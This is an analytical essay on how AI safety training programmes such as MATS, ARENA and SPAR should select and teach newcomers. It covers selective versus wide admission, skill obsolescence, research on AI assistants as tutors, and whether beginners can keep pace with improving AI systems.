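People in the field disagree about how many newcomers to train. Those who favour selective entry argue that a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, and that supervising weaker trainees takes mentors away from their own research. Kairos and Constellation think additional researchers bring smaller returns than they used to, especially outside the top 10% of research talent. They base this on two years of running programmes and conversations with about 30 senior leaders, and give no measurement.

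Kairos and Constellation want more newcomers to train for work other than research, such as managing programmes, running organisations and communicating research, but they do not conclude that the field should admit fewer people overall. They report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while vacancies for other work often attract zero to five. They made this argument while announcing a residency to train people for such work, so they had an interest in it, but they also had direct experience of hiring.

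Advocates of wide entry reply that nobody can reliably identify the top 10% in advance. MATS looks for people the usual routes overlook, and Anthropic does not require a doctorate, publications or previous work in machine learning. SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, and that another mentor may decide differently.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 people apply, and the ten best would each produce work worth 10 units and the others work worth 1 unit each. Suppose also that application scores correlate at 0.5 with later performance, as in the earlier three-tier example.

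| Applicants by score | Expected number of the ten best | Average value per person |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 10 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Next 20 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Remaining 70 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

The true value of a researcher is 90% lower outside the top tenth, but the expected value of a place is only about 36% lower for the next twenty scorers than for the highest ten. Admitting thirty people instead of ten would admit about twice as many of the best researchers. So the steep drop in value outside the top tenth does not by itself justify very narrow admission.

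Advocates of selective entry can answer that thirty people need three times as much supervision as ten. A cheap open course partly avoids this problem, because organisers can admit many people and learn more about them before assigning mentors. Wide entry can also harm the entrants. An experienced public health worker, for example, may leave useful work for a field with few suitable jobs. A short course lets people discover this early, and ARENA considers it just as useful for participants to learn that the field does not suit them as to learn that it does.

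Peer effects play only a small part in this dispute. They would be a reason for selective entry if strong newcomers learned much more from each other than from a mixed group, but admission to the exam schools in Boston and New York gave applicants much stronger peers and barely changed their scores.

### When skills go out of date

A skill that takes years to master is worth less if it soon becomes obsolete. ARENA warns that leading techniques in AI safety can become obsolete "within a matter of months". For its 2026 programmes, it wrote new material on several methods of examining and controlling models, but participants still asked for more on newer topics, such as programming with AI agents.

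Deming and Noray (2020) studied this problem across the American labour market in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*. They used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly employers' skill requirements changed. In their model, the value of experience depends on how fast workers learn on the job and how fast their old skills become obsolete. Graduates in technology-intensive subjects such as computer science and engineering started with a large earnings advantage that declined rapidly. An earlier draft estimated that the advantage of applied science and engineering degrees fell by more than half in the first decade of work. Earnings are an indirect measure of skill, and the study did not cover AI safety.

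Some of a researcher's knowledge goes out of date faster than the rest. Suppose knowledge of particular tools loses 30% of its value each year, while the ability to design a fair experiment loses none. After three years without learning new tools, a senior researcher would have only about a third of the value of their tool knowledge left (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34) but could still design experiments as well as before. A newcomer may then know more about the latest software but be much worse at judging whether a result is believable.

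In a group like this, a single ranking is a poor way to form either tiers or mixed groups. Two people with the same overall score may have a lot to teach each other, or may both lack the same skill. ARENA's optional week is a better model for taught material, because it sorts people separately for each topic. For projects, a director could pair someone who knows the current tools with someone who has designed many experiments.

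Such pairings may not work if newcomers only appear to understand the new technology. For *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI*, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 78 junior consultants who had recently used GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, in an experiment. The consultants' suggestions for managing the model's risks often conflicted with expert advice, partly because they had a poor understanding of what it could do. The interviews took place in 2023, when the technology was new to almost everyone, and newcomers who have since trained with it may know more.

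### AI assistants as teachers

The case for mixing depends on weaker trainees needing stronger ones to explain things. An AI assistant can now do much of this explaining at any hour, without taking up a colleague's time. Beginners may also find it less embarrassing to ask an assistant. If assistants teach as well as peers do, weaker trainees lose less from tiering and strong trainees have less explaining to do.

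Randomised studies suggest that an AI assistant's effect on learning depends on how people use it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints, and some without AI. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and those with the hint version scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The hint version largely avoided this harm.

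*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar problem among 52 mostly junior programmers who were learning an unfamiliar software library. Those randomly given an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to do better than people who let the assistant write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so that comparison does not establish cause.

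*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with a class in a Harvard physics course. Students learned more in less time with the tutor than in the class, which included discussion with other students. This is the most direct evidence that an assistant can replace explanations from peers, but it concerns material with known answers. All three studies used weaker AI systems than those of late 2026, and none measured research skill.

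Peers may still help in ways an assistant does not. One ARENA participant said the programme helped mainly by providing the structure and motivation to do the work at all, more than by speeding up learning. Students in Cape Town also said they learned from their dormmates how to divide their time. A director could let assistants handle routine explanations and use group time to review plans, question results and meet possible collaborators.

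ARENA's surveys are rough evidence on whether self-study is replacing taught programmes. Participants estimated that learning the material on transformers and interpretability by themselves would have taken 3.2 weeks in early 2026 and 2.4 weeks in mid-2026. For the whole programme, the estimate hardly changed, from 9.4 to 9.6 weeks. These are guesses by people who had chosen a taught programme, and the material had also changed, but they do not suggest that AI assistants had made the programme unnecessary.

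AI assistance also makes trainees harder to rank. A trainee who gets an AI model to write good code may look as skilled as one who could have written it alone. MATS bars applicants from using language models to write their applications, except on tests that allow it.

### Whether newcomers can catch up with AI systems

Some people in the field expect that perhaps half of those who start studying AI safety in the coming year will never be as good at research as the best AI systems. If a beginner needs two years to reach the level of today's systems, and the systems improve by the same amount in that time, the beginner will still be as far behind as at the start. People who hold this view would spend less on introductory courses and more on those who can contribute soon.

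One answer is that much of the field's value comes from work other than research, such as advising governments and explaining the risks to the public. Kairos and Constellation argue for training organisers and managers because they think AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. A sceptic can reply that newcomers who cannot contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, even if they later do other work.

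Another answer is that newcomers will improve along with AI systems, because they can use those systems. A person who directs several AI agents may contribute without years of experience and without being better than the agents at each task. But this person still needs to know which problems matter and when to distrust a result, because otherwise another AI agent could do the directing.

Advocates of wide entry add that some newcomers start doing useful work within a year. That is difficult for those who take the full route of a six-week BlueDot course, then ARENA, SPAR and a summer at MATS. Based on the 2026 dates, this route would take at least 16 months, counting each programme from its application deadline to its end and ignoring gaps between programmes. Some of the techniques from the first course could be out of date by then. MATS does not require previous experience in AI safety, so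 an applicant who already has strong research skills can skip most of the route.
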